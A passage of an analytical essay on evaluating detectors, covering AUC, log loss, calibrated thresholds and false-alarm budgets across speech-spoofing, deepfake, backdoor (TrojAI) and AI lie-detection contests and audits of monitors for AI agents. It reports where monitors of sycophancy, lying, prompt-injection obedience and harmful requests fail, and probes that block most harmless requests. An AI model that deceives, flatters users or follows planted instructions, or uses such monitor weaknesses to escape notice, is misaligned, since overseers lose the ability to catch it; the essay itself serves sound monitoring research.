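Researchers who work on speech have measured both for years, using a detection cost function. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs evaluations of systems that detect whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, give the cost as

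cost = miss rate + β × FPR, where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π.

This is the expected cost per case from earlier, divided by (1 − c)π. The evaluator chooses π to match the intended use, so the mix of cases in the test set doesn't affect the result. NIST scales the cost so that 1 is the lowest value achievable without using the scores.

Entrants must submit log-likelihood ratios, each the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the recording would be if the person were speaking than if they were not. If a system's ratios are right, accepting every recording that scores above ln β minimizes the expected cost. The "actual" cost uses that threshold, and the "minimum" cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. The difference between them is the loss from a badly set threshold.

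In 2021, NIST ranked entrants by actual cost, averaged over two thresholds announced in advance. It assumed that the target speaker was speaking in 1% or 5% of recordings and weighted misses and false alarms equally, so β was 99 or 19 and the thresholds were about 4.6 and 2.9. A log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence in a recording independently of the base rate, so the same scores work at both thresholds. NIST still required these ratios in its 2024 evaluation.

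ASVspoof 5, a contest for detectors of faked speech, ranked entrants by minimum cost instead. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports both costs for every entry. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, so β was 1.9. (They use "miss" for a rejected genuine recording, but here it still means a fake that gets through.) Entrants could use outside data in the open condition but not in the closed one.

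| Entry | Condition | Rank | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | Open | 1 | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 | Open | 2 | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 | Open | 3 | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T32 | Closed | 1 | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T24 | Closed | 3 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

At the preset threshold, the winner of the open condition accepted every recording, including all the fakes. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, and the threshold for accepting a recording as genuine was −0.64. Fifteen of the 34 open entries had an actual cost of 1 or more. Ranking by actual cost would have put T27 first in the open condition and T24 first in the closed one.

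T45 is not necessarily a bad detector. The contest encouraged but did not require log-likelihood ratios, and the ranking gave no credit for them. In *ASVspoof 5*, a later paper on the contest, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) treated T45's scores as probabilities and replaced each score y with ln(y/(1 − y)), which removed most of the problem. They recommend reporting both costs, because a high actual cost could come from poor discrimination or from a bad threshold, which is much easier to fix. They say future contests may rank entrants by a metric that is sensitive to calibration.

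### The detector that answered "No"

The case against fixed thresholds is strongest when nobody chose the threshold deliberately. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. When the task was to detect sycophancy, where the other model tells users what they want to hear, the oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83.

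The oracle answered "No" to almost everything, but it leaned less strongly towards "No" when the model was being sycophantic. The AUC was calculated from the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". Using the oracle's answer directly sets a threshold of zero on that difference, and nearly every case fell on the same side. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had earlier reported that such oracles did little better than chance on tasks like this one. Bauer and colleagues attribute that result largely to the threshold and recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions. They also found that rewording the question changed AUC much less than it changed accuracy.

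That advice suits research, but an operator who deployed the oracle as it stood would have caught almost nothing. Even with a good threshold, an AUC of 0.83 may not be enough. If each class's scores followed a bell curve and the two curves had equal width, the best balanced accuracy would be about 75%, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% would be about 16%. Setting the threshold on a few held-out examples would have avoided the misleading 0.50 while still showing how many mistakes a user should expect.

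### Gao's audit of agent monitors

Gao argues for fixed thresholds by testing how several monitors with good AUCs performed once their thresholds were locked. Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data, with 95% confidence that the FPR would not exceed a limit of 5% or 10%, and then applied it once to the test data. Some monitors used a probe on the model's activations, and "joint" monitors combined a probe with features of the visible text.

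| What the monitor predicts | Monitor | AUC | TPR and FPR, 5% budget | TPR and FPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | Joint | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse | Joint | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 5%, 0% | 53%, 18.7% |
| The same | Probe, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% |
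| Whether a web agent will fail its task | Probe, last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The planted instructions came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tool outputs contain instructions from an attacker. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed. At the 5% false-alarm budget, the probe with an AUC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 cases that had an unsafe attempt.

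The first monitor's 64% is its TPR at an FPR that turned out to be 0.7%, not 5%. Gao had only 69 harmless inputs for calibration and had to set the threshold at the highest score among them. With more harmless inputs, the threshold could have been lower and the TPR higher. The refusal monitors had 372 harmless units, and their missed detections at an FPR of 5% seem to come mostly from overlap between the scores of refusals and harmless units. Even without the safety margin for confidence, the probe alone caught only 75% of refusals.

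The probe's failure to detect any of the 38 unsafe cases is also less dramatic than it looks. The AUC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, so the two numbers measure different tasks. The probe was part of a secondary analysis, and 38 is below the minimum of 40 unsafe cases that Gao set in advance. A true detection rate of up to about 9% would be compatible with the result, though that would still be poor for a monitor with such a high AUC.

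The 18.7% false-alarm rate is stronger evidence that something went wrong. The last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases at a threshold meant to allow at most 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. An overall rate can also hide a concentration of false alarms in one kind of task. At the 5% budget, a text-based monitor's two false alarms both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where its FPR was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

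Some of Gao's results favour activation monitors, and Gao does not conclude that they fail in general. Adding a probe to the text-based monitor for high-stakes inputs raised its AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but at the 5% budget its TPR rose from 38% to 64%, while its FPR rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

AUC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate can move in opposite directions. In the refusal task, Gao retrained the probe to maximise partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. Its full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected by AUC would have kept the original probe, which was worse at that budget. This was an exploratory experiment, run after Gao had seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but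 not how to train a better monitor.

### Ten chances to raise a false alarm

The alarm unit is the level at which a false alarm burdens the operator. It may be a message, a task, a user or a whole run, and a false-positive rate (FPR) means little unless the evaluator specifies which.

Suppose a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, with an FPR of 5% on each check. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

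1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 40%.

Real checks are seldom independent, so with ten checks, a 5% FPR per check means only that the rate per task is between 5% and 50%. The rate is 5% if every task that sets off one check sets off all ten, and 50% if no two checks ever go off in the same task.

| Checks per task | If alarms coincide | If independent | If alarms never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
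| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |

More test data can improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate per check, but even a perfect estimate leaves the rate per task unknown. The solution is to score each task by its highest score and set the threshold on those maxima, which accounts for any dependence between checks.

Limiting the false-alarm rate for a whole task usually requires a much higher threshold than applying the same limit to each check. With ten independent checks, a 5% limit per task allows a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5% per check. A harmful task may give the monitor several chances at detection, but it may also contain only one harmful step. When Gao allowed one attempt per case, the text-based monitor for planted instructions caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. With ten attempts, it caught 5%. The one-attempt comparison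 included only 14 unsafe cases, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The right unit depends on what a flag triggers. The task is a reasonable unit if a flag pauses one task for a quick check, but the unit should be the customer if a flag suspends their account. A customer who runs 50 harmless tasks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance of being suspended. Gao's ten attempts represent a system that lets an agent retry, and Gao treats them as a stress test rather than an estimate for ordinary use. A system that stops the agent at the first alarm would need its own evaluation, because the alarm would prevent any later attempts.

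### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator who promises an FPR of at most 5% needs enough harmless cases to support the promise. The strictest threshold that calibration data can justify is the highest score among the harmless units, so that none of them raises an alarm. Suppose some threshold really has an FPR of 5%. The chance that *m* independent harmless units all stay below it is 0.95^*m*. To have 95% confidence that the true FPR is no higher than 5%, this chance must be at most 5%:

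0.95^*m* ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The operator therefore needs at least 59. For other budgets, one minus the budget replaces 0.95 on the left, and the answer is close to three divided by the budget.

| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are the minimum numbers needed to justify any threshold, and the resulting threshold will usually be stricter than the budget requires. A new harmless unit has on average a 1 in 60 chance of outscoring the highest of 59, so an operator who certifies 5% this way should expect an FPR of about 1.7%. Leaving the rest of the budget unused means fewer detections. With 93 units, the operator can tolerate one alarm and still certify 5%. Larger calibration sets bring the expected FPR closer to the budget.

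Gao's web-agent monitor had 23 independent harmless units, too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-positive rate on the test data was therefore zero. Gao reports this result as an abstention, but an evaluator could have mistaken it for a success.

Units have to be independent, which often reduces the usable size of a large dataset. Gao's test of planted instructions began with 1,165 completed attempts, but they came from repeated runs of the same cases. After removing attempts in which the monitor had nothing to check, 82 separate cases remained. A developer of a chatbot filter can easily collect 3,000 harmless conversations from different users, but collecting 3,000 separate harmless tasks to test a monitor of agents that work for hours could be very expensive. It is therefore worth checking how many tasks support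 an advertised FPR of 0.1% for such a monitor.

### Noise at a single threshold

Even with enough test cases, the TPR at a single low FPR can depend on a handful of them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless cases and the evaluator sets the threshold so that only one scores above it, for a measured FPR of 0.1%. The true FPR could easily be anything from 0.04% to 0.5%, because the position of the second-highest score depends largely on chance. The sleeper-agent probe's TPR more than tripled between FPRs of 0.1% and 1%. On a curve that steep, an FPR error of this size could change the reported TPR by tens of percentage points.

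The limited number of harmful cases also adds noise. With 100 harmful cases and a true TPR of 60%, the standard error of the measured TPR is about five percentage points. If there are only 38, each case changes the measured TPR by 2.6 points.

In an extreme example from Gao's results, the text-based monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94% depending on the random seed. Each of the ten attempts at a case used a different seed, so Gao could repeat the evaluation ten times with one attempt per case. Changing the seed also changed which cases had an unsafe outcome and which harmless cases set the threshold, so the range is not the error of a single fixed measurement. But a developer who had run only one seed could have reported 5% or 94% in good faith.

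Log-space AUC is less noisy but doesn't describe any one threshold. An evaluator who needs a single operating point should at least report the counts behind both rates, and ideally a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the threshold.

### Thresholds that fail on new data

A confidence guarantee applies only if new harmless cases resemble the calibration cases. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, gives a mild example of what happens when they don't. *WeDefense* calibrated two detectors on ASVspoof 5's development data. This cut the better detector's actual cost by 61% on the development data and by 46% on the evaluation data, which contained different attacks. It cut the other detector's actual cost by 62% and 18%.

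A detector can fail badly when its threshold is carried over to new data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a leading detector of faked speech on recordings of public figures collected online, keeping the threshold that worked on its original benchmark. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the FPR and the miss rate are the same, rose from 0.21% on the benchmark to 11.2% on the new recordings. This understated the failure at the old threshold, where the detector rejected 78.7% of genuine speech and missed 0.3% of the fakes. The average of those two error rates (one minus balanced accuracy) was 39.5%. Genuine recordings still mostly scored higher than fakes, but the scores of both had shifted relative to the threshold.

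Zhou and Wang then tried seven corrections that need no labels from the new data, and none was reliable. The most successful one assumed that the top quarter of the new scores were genuine and the bottom quarter were fake, then fitted a threshold between them. It reduced the average error from 39.5% to 24.4% on the first dataset. On a second dataset, where 96% of recordings were fake, both quarters consisted mostly of fakes. The corrected detector accepted everything, which raised the average error from 17% to 50%. The study covers only one detector, so the sizes of these changes may not generalise, but other corrections that guess the base rate should also fail when the guess is wrong.

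Operators who look for rare harm can keep false alarms within the budget without any labels. If they know that at most one case in 1,000 is harmful, they can set the threshold to flag 1% of recent traffic. The FPR must then be between about 0.9% and 1%, however the scores have changed. Setting the threshold this way can't restore detections that the monitor has lost.

A new threshold is also not enough when the scores no longer rank harmful inputs above harmless ones as reliably. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful requests in a calibration set. On a broad test, the probes' AUCs were 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic, such as deploying malware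 and analysing it for a legitimate investigation. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They had blocked at most 1.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a separate set of challenging harmless prompts, so a developer who checked false alarms only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

The AUCs on the pairs had fallen to between 0.70 and 0.86. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the miss and false-alarm rates was still 23% to 33%. Other kinds of probe, trained on the original data, had the opposite problem: they blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Language models wrote the pairs to be hard to tell apart, so real traffic would probably produce fewer errors. Training on such pairs helped far more than moving the threshold. Schwarz tried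 this for three models, and classifiers trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest had an average error of 4% to 11%.

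## Four detection contests and what their metrics produced

When many teams compete on one metric, their entries give some evidence of what that metric encourages. TrojAI, the US government's backdoor-detection programme, ranked detectors by log loss and later by AUC. Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 contest in detecting lies told by language models, changed from balanced accuracy to AUC while teams were still submitting. One large deepfake-detection contest used log loss in 2020, and another used AUC in 2024.

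### Backdoors: from log loss to AUC

TrojAI was a program of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and NIST ran the tests. In each round, NIST released a set of AI models, some clean and some trojaned, for teams to train their detectors on. The teams submitted their detectors to a server that ran them on unseen models. A team could submit about every 12 hours and could raise its score by trial and error, so NIST kept a third set of models to check for overfitting.

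The organisers found that the early detectors' probabilities were often on the right side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated, which log loss penalised. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and learned to clip their forecasts, which caps the penalty for a confident mistake. The organisers eventually made AUC the main metric because they thought it summarised detection ability better and didn't penalise bad calibration.

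One of their examples compares two forecasts of the probability that a clean model has a trojan, 1.0 and 0.9. Both are wrong at a threshold of 0.5, but log loss punishes the first far more. This is a flaw in log loss only if 0.5 is the right threshold. If one detector gives a trojaned model a probability of 0 and another gives it 0.1, both are again wrong at 0.5. But an agency that thinks a missed trojan is 20 times as bad as a needless inspection should inspect any model with a probability above about 5%. It would catch the trojan with the second detector and miss it with the first.

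If the aim was to reward detectors for classifying models correctly at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was the natural replacement. A detector can misclassify every clean model at that threshold and still get a perfect AUC. The switch to AUC therefore removed the penalty for bad calibration without rewarding what the organisers had liked about the early detectors.

Whether calibration was wasted effort depends on who would use the detector. A company with hundreds of downloaded models can inspect the highest-scoring ones first, which requires only a ranking. Someone deciding whether to install a single model has nothing to rank it against, so they need the score to be an accurate probability.

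The contest's probabilities would need adjusting for that person, because trojans are presumably much rarer among downloaded models than they were in the contest. Adjusting for a new base rate requires calibrated probabilities to start from, so the teams' work would still have been useful if a given score meant the same thing on new kinds of model.

That condition is doubtful, because TrojAI's rounds covered different tasks and architectures, and the later ones came with fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned. Two models are too few to learn how often a model that scores 0.8 has a trojan. In those rounds, a team's log loss would have depended heavily on whether its calibration from earlier rounds happened to carry over. I find this a better argument for AUC than the one about 0.5, at least for comparing research methods. It also suggests that the detectors weren't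 ready for someone with a single model to check.

Clipping is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on whether teams based their limits on held-out models or only wanted to avoid a disastrous score. The organisers describe it as a way to avoid harsh penalties, but the same limit could serve both purposes.

Sorting an old leaderboard by AUC instead of log loss could give a misleading picture of the effect of the change. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, explains why. The main table lists only each team's submission with the lowest log loss, along with that submission's Brier score and AUC. Suppose Team 1 has made two submissions, one with a log loss of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.90, and the other with a log loss of 0.60 and an AUC of 0.95. Team 2's only submission has a log loss of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.92. The table shows Team 1 ahead on log loss and Team 2 ahead on AUC, but Team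 1 would have won a contest on AUC with its other submission. A fair comparison has to use every submission, and even that is limited because the teams built them all to do well on log loss.

### Lies: from balanced accuracy to AUC

Aletheia's Quest ran in July 2026, with a prize pool of $50,000. Nine teams had prepared datasets in which language models lied, either because a prompt encouraged them to or because they had been trained to. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when under no pressure to lie. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller language model as a judge. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's activations.

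Most of the information below about scores comes from one team, EleutherAI, a research group that led both leaderboards for most of the month. Each detector returned a score and a separate yes-or-no verdict for every transcript. For the first three weeks, the leaderboard ranked the 19 teams by balanced accuracy, which depends only on the verdicts. Then it switched to AUC, which depends only on the scores.

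EleutherAI gives no reason for the switch. Before the contest, the organisers had already announced in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) that the average AUC on hidden datasets would decide the final ranking, so they may simply have wanted the practice leaderboard to use the same metric. The top leaderboard scores also won weekly prizes, so at first a well-placed threshold could help a team win money, though it had no effect on the final ranking. Some entrants still set a threshold. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, for example, came with a stored one.

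EleutherAI published both metrics for its own detectors and for the organisers' baselines. The two practice datasets, Iris and Notus, each contained lies from three model families: Nemotron, Qwen and Gemma. The table's last column is a rough estimate of the balanced accuracy each detector could have reached with the best threshold. It assumes, as in the earlier activation oracle example, that the scores of lies and of honest answers follow bell curves of equal width.

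| Detector | Tested on | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Best possible, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | Iris, average of three models | 0.961 | 0.821 | 0.89 |
| Baseline follow-up probe | Iris, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.95 |
| Baseline mean probe | Iris, Qwen | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.88 |
| Baseline "dyl" probe | Iris, Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.77 |
| Baseline "dyl" probe | Iris, Gemma | 0.338 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
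| EleutherAI, black-box | All six tests | 0.926 | 0.832 | 0.85 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | All six tests | 0.945 | 0.890 | 0.88 |

The "dyl" probe is probably Did-You-Lie, which Cooney and colleagues introduced. It usually scored Qwen's lies above Qwen's honest answers, but scored Gemma's lies below Gemma's honest answers. Its balanced accuracy is 0.500 in both rows, the same as for a detector that flags everything or nothing. A researcher who saw only that number would conclude that the probe had learned nothing in either case, and would miss the useful signal on Qwen and the misleading one on Gemma.

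*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers whose makers helped to organise the contest. In one of its datasets, a model falsely says it doesn't know the answers to questions about hazardous subjects. One probe had an AUC of 0.936 on these lies, but it flagged none of the 139 at the benchmark's usual threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

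EleutherAI's own detectors achieved balanced accuracies about as high as their AUCs allowed, as one would expect from a team that had competed on that metric for three weeks. But the comparison is a little unfair to the baselines if their thresholds were meant to keep false alarms rare, as the usual threshold on Liars' Bench is. A threshold that flagged exactly 1% of honest answers would have given the "dyl" probe a balanced accuracy of only about 0.60 on Qwen's answers, even with an AUC of 0.854.

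Averaged over all six tests, the mean probe baseline has a higher AUC than the follow-up probe baseline (0.644 against 0.632) but lower balanced accuracy (0.538 against 0.555). I wouldn't read much into this reversal, because it comes entirely from Qwen's answers on Iris, where the follow-up probe's threshold was much better placed. Without that test, the mean probe would be ahead on both metrics, and both probes would be close to chance on balanced accuracy.

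The metric had a larger effect on the answer the contest was meant to provide. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for teams to build the datasets, asked how much access to a model's internals improves detection over black-box methods. EleutherAI's white-box detector beat its black-box one by 0.019 on AUC and by 0.058 on balanced accuracy. By the bell-curve estimate, the difference in AUC corresponds to only about 0.03 in balanced accuracy. The other half of the balanced-accuracy gap seems to come from better-placed thresholds, which a black-box detector could have had too. On this evidence, AUC more cleanly measures the benefit of internal access, which was small for this team.

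The switch from balanced accuracy to AUC also makes it hard to track the teams' progress. Going into the fourth week, EleutherAI had a balanced accuracy of 0.890 and its closest rival, SAIN, had 0.833. After the switch, EleutherAI's AUC was 0.945 and SAIN's was around 0.90. SAIN could have reached 0.90 without improving, because a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.833 and a well-placed threshold would have an AUC of about 0.91. EleutherAI nevertheless describes the change as a jump that closed much of the gap. SAIN's later rise from around 0.90 to about 0.97 was a real improvement, since both numbers are AUCs, and it put SAIN ahead of EleutherAI on the last day.

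EleutherAI argues that the Iris dataset was too easy, because the baseline judge had nearly solved it before anyone competed. That seems right by AUC, since EleutherAI's black-box detector raised the average on Iris only from 0.961 to 0.966. But balanced accuracy left more room for improvement, and EleutherAI raised the average from 0.821 to 0.901. Most of that gain must have come from turning scores into verdicts more accurately, because the scores already ranked the answers well. Iris was also far from solved for an operator who needs an FPR of 1%, since under the bell-curve assumption an AUC of 0.961 means catching only about 57% of lies at that rate.

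The other dataset, Notus, was much harder. The baseline judge had an average AUC of 0.556 and a balanced accuracy of 0.541. EleutherAI's black-box detector improved on both metrics, with an AUC of 0.885 and a balanced accuracy of 0.763.

Scores on the hidden datasets were lower than the best ones on the practice leaderboard. Al Zami and colleagues compared their detectors with 30 published entries on eight of the ten hidden datasets. The top entry averaged an AUC of 0.868. The best white-box AUC on each dataset ranged from 0.610, on transcripts of the game Blood on the Clocktower, to 0.992. An average over datasets rewards a detector for doing well on many kinds of lie, but it can be high even when no detector can catch one of those kinds.

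The hidden datasets also differed in how often the models lied, from 15% of the answers in one to 76% in another. This variation is a good reason to prefer AUC or balanced accuracy to plain accuracy. A contest scored on log loss would have partly tested how well entrants guessed the share of lies in each dataset.

Detectors with similar AUCs can catch different shares of lies at the same false positive rate, as Al Zami and colleagues found on Liars' Bench. They compared two detectors that read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The average AUCs over five datasets were 0.906 and 0.899, too close to separate statistically. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, the first detector caught 38% of the lies and the second caught 47%. Ranking by AUC would have placed the two nearly level, or put the one that caught fewer lies at those thresholds first.

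### Deepfakes: log loss in 2020

The Deepfake Detection Challenge drew 2,114 participants, who submitted more than 35,000 models. The organisers ranked the models by log loss on 10,000 hidden videos, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.428. A program that answered 50% for every video would have scored 0.693.

Meta reported an accuracy of 65.18% for the winning model. This figure is almost certainly the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers, not the share of videos it classified correctly. Raising e to the power of minus the winner's exact log loss, 0.42798, gives this mean as 0.6518, which matches Meta's figure to all four digits. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to make log loss easier to picture.

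The difference matters because 65% sounds barely better than chance, whereas a calibrated detector with a log loss of 0.428 would classify between 69% and 85% of videos correctly. Its accuracy would be 69% if it gave some videos a 0% or 100% probability of being fake and the rest 50%, and 85% if it were equally confident about every video. The winner may not have been calibrated, so its true accuracy could lie outside this range. Meta's statement that no participant reached 70% accuracy has the same problem, and probably means that nobody had a log loss below 0.357.

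The top scores were also very close. The runner-up's log loss was 0.42842, only 0.00044 higher than the winner's. Over 10,000 videos, that gap adds up to 4.4, which is less than the penalty for giving a single fake a 1% probability of being fake. If the runner-up had given one such video 90% instead of 1%, it would have won. The tenth-placed team was a more meaningful 0.024 behind the winner.

Teams could follow their progress on a public leaderboard that used a different set of videos, but the final ranking was very different. Seferbekov, the winner, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the teams that finished second to fifth had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. The best public "accuracy" was 82.56%, which corresponds to a log loss of about 0.19, less than half the winner's final loss.

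Meta takes this as evidence that detectors struggle to generalise to unfamiliar fakes, and that is surely part of the explanation. The share of fakes was the same in both sets, so a change in the base rate wasn't the cause. But log loss also rises if a detector still ranks unfamiliar videos fairly well but is far too confident. Part of the reshuffle may therefore have been due to calibration, with overconfident teams falling in the ranking and cautious ones rising. Reporting an AUC next to each log loss would have helped to show how large that part was.

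The winners' designs show only hints of caution about extreme forecasts. Some winners trained their models on blends of a real face and a fake one, with the fake proportion as the target. A model trained to answer 0.3 for a face that is 30% fake probably gives fewer forecasts near 0 or 1, which helps under log loss when the test contains surprises. But Meta lists blending among ways to make training data more varied, which alone could explain why teams used it. Meta also found it useful to combine the forecasts of several models. Averaging forecasts pulls them towards the middle wherever the models disagree, so it also protects against large penalties.

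### Deepfakes: AUC in 2024

A later contest suggests that log loss wasn't the main reason for combining models. *Inclusion 2024 · Global Multimedia Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that had 1,500 teams and measured detection by AUC. The top three teams in its image track also combined several models. AUC doesn't penalize extreme forecasts, so they must have done it because the combination ranked images better.

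AUC didn't encourage teams to get the probabilities right. JTGroup, which won the image track, reported both log loss and AUC for the networks it trained. One network separated the real and fake training images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999, but its log loss was 0.267. Calibrated probabilities with that separation would have a log loss of around 0.01. Some of the difference may come from how the team computed its training loss, so the exact size is uncertain. But the team had no reason to close the gap, because doing so would not have improved its ranking.

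JTGroup's final entry had an AUC of 0.981 on the public test set, which contained kinds of forgery that the training images did not. Zhang and colleagues still concluded that the best detectors weren't good enough to use. In an identity check with many users, they wrote, a system should reject no more than one genuine person in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. They found that detection was too weak at such strict thresholds, where entries differed by as much as 50%.

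The audio-video track shows this most clearly. The table gives the share of fakes of unfamiliar kinds that the top three teams caught at several false positive rates.

| False-positive rate | chuxiliyixiaosa (1st) | ShuKing (2nd) | The Illusion Hunters (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.4% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| 5% | 37.5% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| 2% | 22.9% | 27.2% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 22.8% | 2.0% |

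The winner is well ahead at an FPR of 10%, but the runner-up is ahead at 2% and below, and their curves cross at about 3.7%. If a bank checked a million genuine customers and 1,000 fakes of new kinds, and could tolerate rejecting 10,000 of the customers (an FPR of 1%), it would catch about 155 of the fakes with the winner's detector and 228 with the runner-up's. Both results are poor, and even a 1% FPR is ten times the highest that the organisers thought acceptable.

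The third-placed entry was only slightly better than chance on these fakes. It applied a simple classifier to average features of the soundtrack and didn't use the pictures, so it couldn't have detected a fake face with genuine audio. It may have done better on familiar fakes.

The same caution applies to the top two. The table covers only unfamiliar forgeries, while the contest ranked teams on all the test clips and gave a fifth of the final score to their technical reports, so the runner-up might not have won under a stricter metric. The result would also depend on which stricter metric the organisers chose. Even on unfamiliar forgeries, partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% would probably still have put the winner first. If TPR is averaged on a logarithmic scale between FPRs of 1% and 10%, the two are almost tied, at 31.4% and 31.1%. Only a metric concentrated on FPRs below about 4% would clearly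 favour the runner-up.

Zhang and colleagues measured TPR at low FPRs only as an extra, but they could have ranked entries by it. The hidden test set for this track had 33,780 genuine clips, so an FPR of 0.1% would mean about 34 false alarms, enough for a fairly stable threshold. At 0.01%, only about three genuine clips would have determined the threshold, and the ranking would have been mostly noise.

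### Separating the metric from everything else

None of these organisers assigned metrics to teams at random, and much else changed each time the metric did. During the programme, TrojAI moved from models trained from scratch to fine-tuned language models and gave teams less training data. In Aletheia's Quest, the switch came as competition intensified and the deadline approached. The deepfake contests were four years apart, with different forgeries, detectors and organisers. The high AUCs of the 2024 entries and the mediocre log loss of the 2020 winner therefore don't show which metric produces better detectors.

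Comparisons of the same entry on two metrics don't have this problem. The "dyl" probe's scores on Qwen's answers had an AUC of 0.854 but led to verdicts no better than guessing, and the 2024 runner-up caught more unfamiliar fakes than the winner at an FPR of 1%. These cases show that the choice of metric can change which detector looks best, or whether a detector looks useful at all, but not what the teams would have built if they had aimed at a different metric from the start. Neither the 2024 winner nor the runner-up tried to maximise detection at an FPR of 1%, and the winner might have beaten the runner-up if both had.

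TrojAI's account of calibration and clipping is the best evidence that a metric changed what teams did, because both are direct responses to log loss and neither can improve AUC. The organisers gave that account to explain why they dropped log loss, so they may have remembered the wasted effort more readily than the useful part. EleutherAI's well-placed thresholds are weaker evidence, since the contest required verdicts from every team and a careful team might have set good thresholds anyway.

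## How competing for a prize changes what entrants submit

Contest organisers usually give prizes to the top few entries instead of paying every entrant according to its score. A proper scoring rule then no longer rewards honesty, because entrants who want a prize care about their chance of winning one, and a gamble can raise that chance while making their expected score worse. Nearly all the research on this concerns people who forecast elections, wars or basketball games, so applying it to classifiers requires further argument.

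### Ten forecasters and one prize

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a probability of 0.6, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 0.6, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the tie-break. If one of them reports 1.0 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning increases to 60%. However, their expected Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

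Reporting 0.61 would have worked just as well, while barely lowering the expected score. But the other nine entrants can do the same, and each then has a reason to go slightly higher than the rest. Once several have reached 1.0, they have to share the prize, and a forecast of 0 starts to look attractive. If they all know each other's beliefs, they can settle at six forecasts of 1 and four of 0. Each entrant then has a 10% chance of winning again, and nobody gains by switching. The individual forecasts are now useless, although their average is still 0.6.

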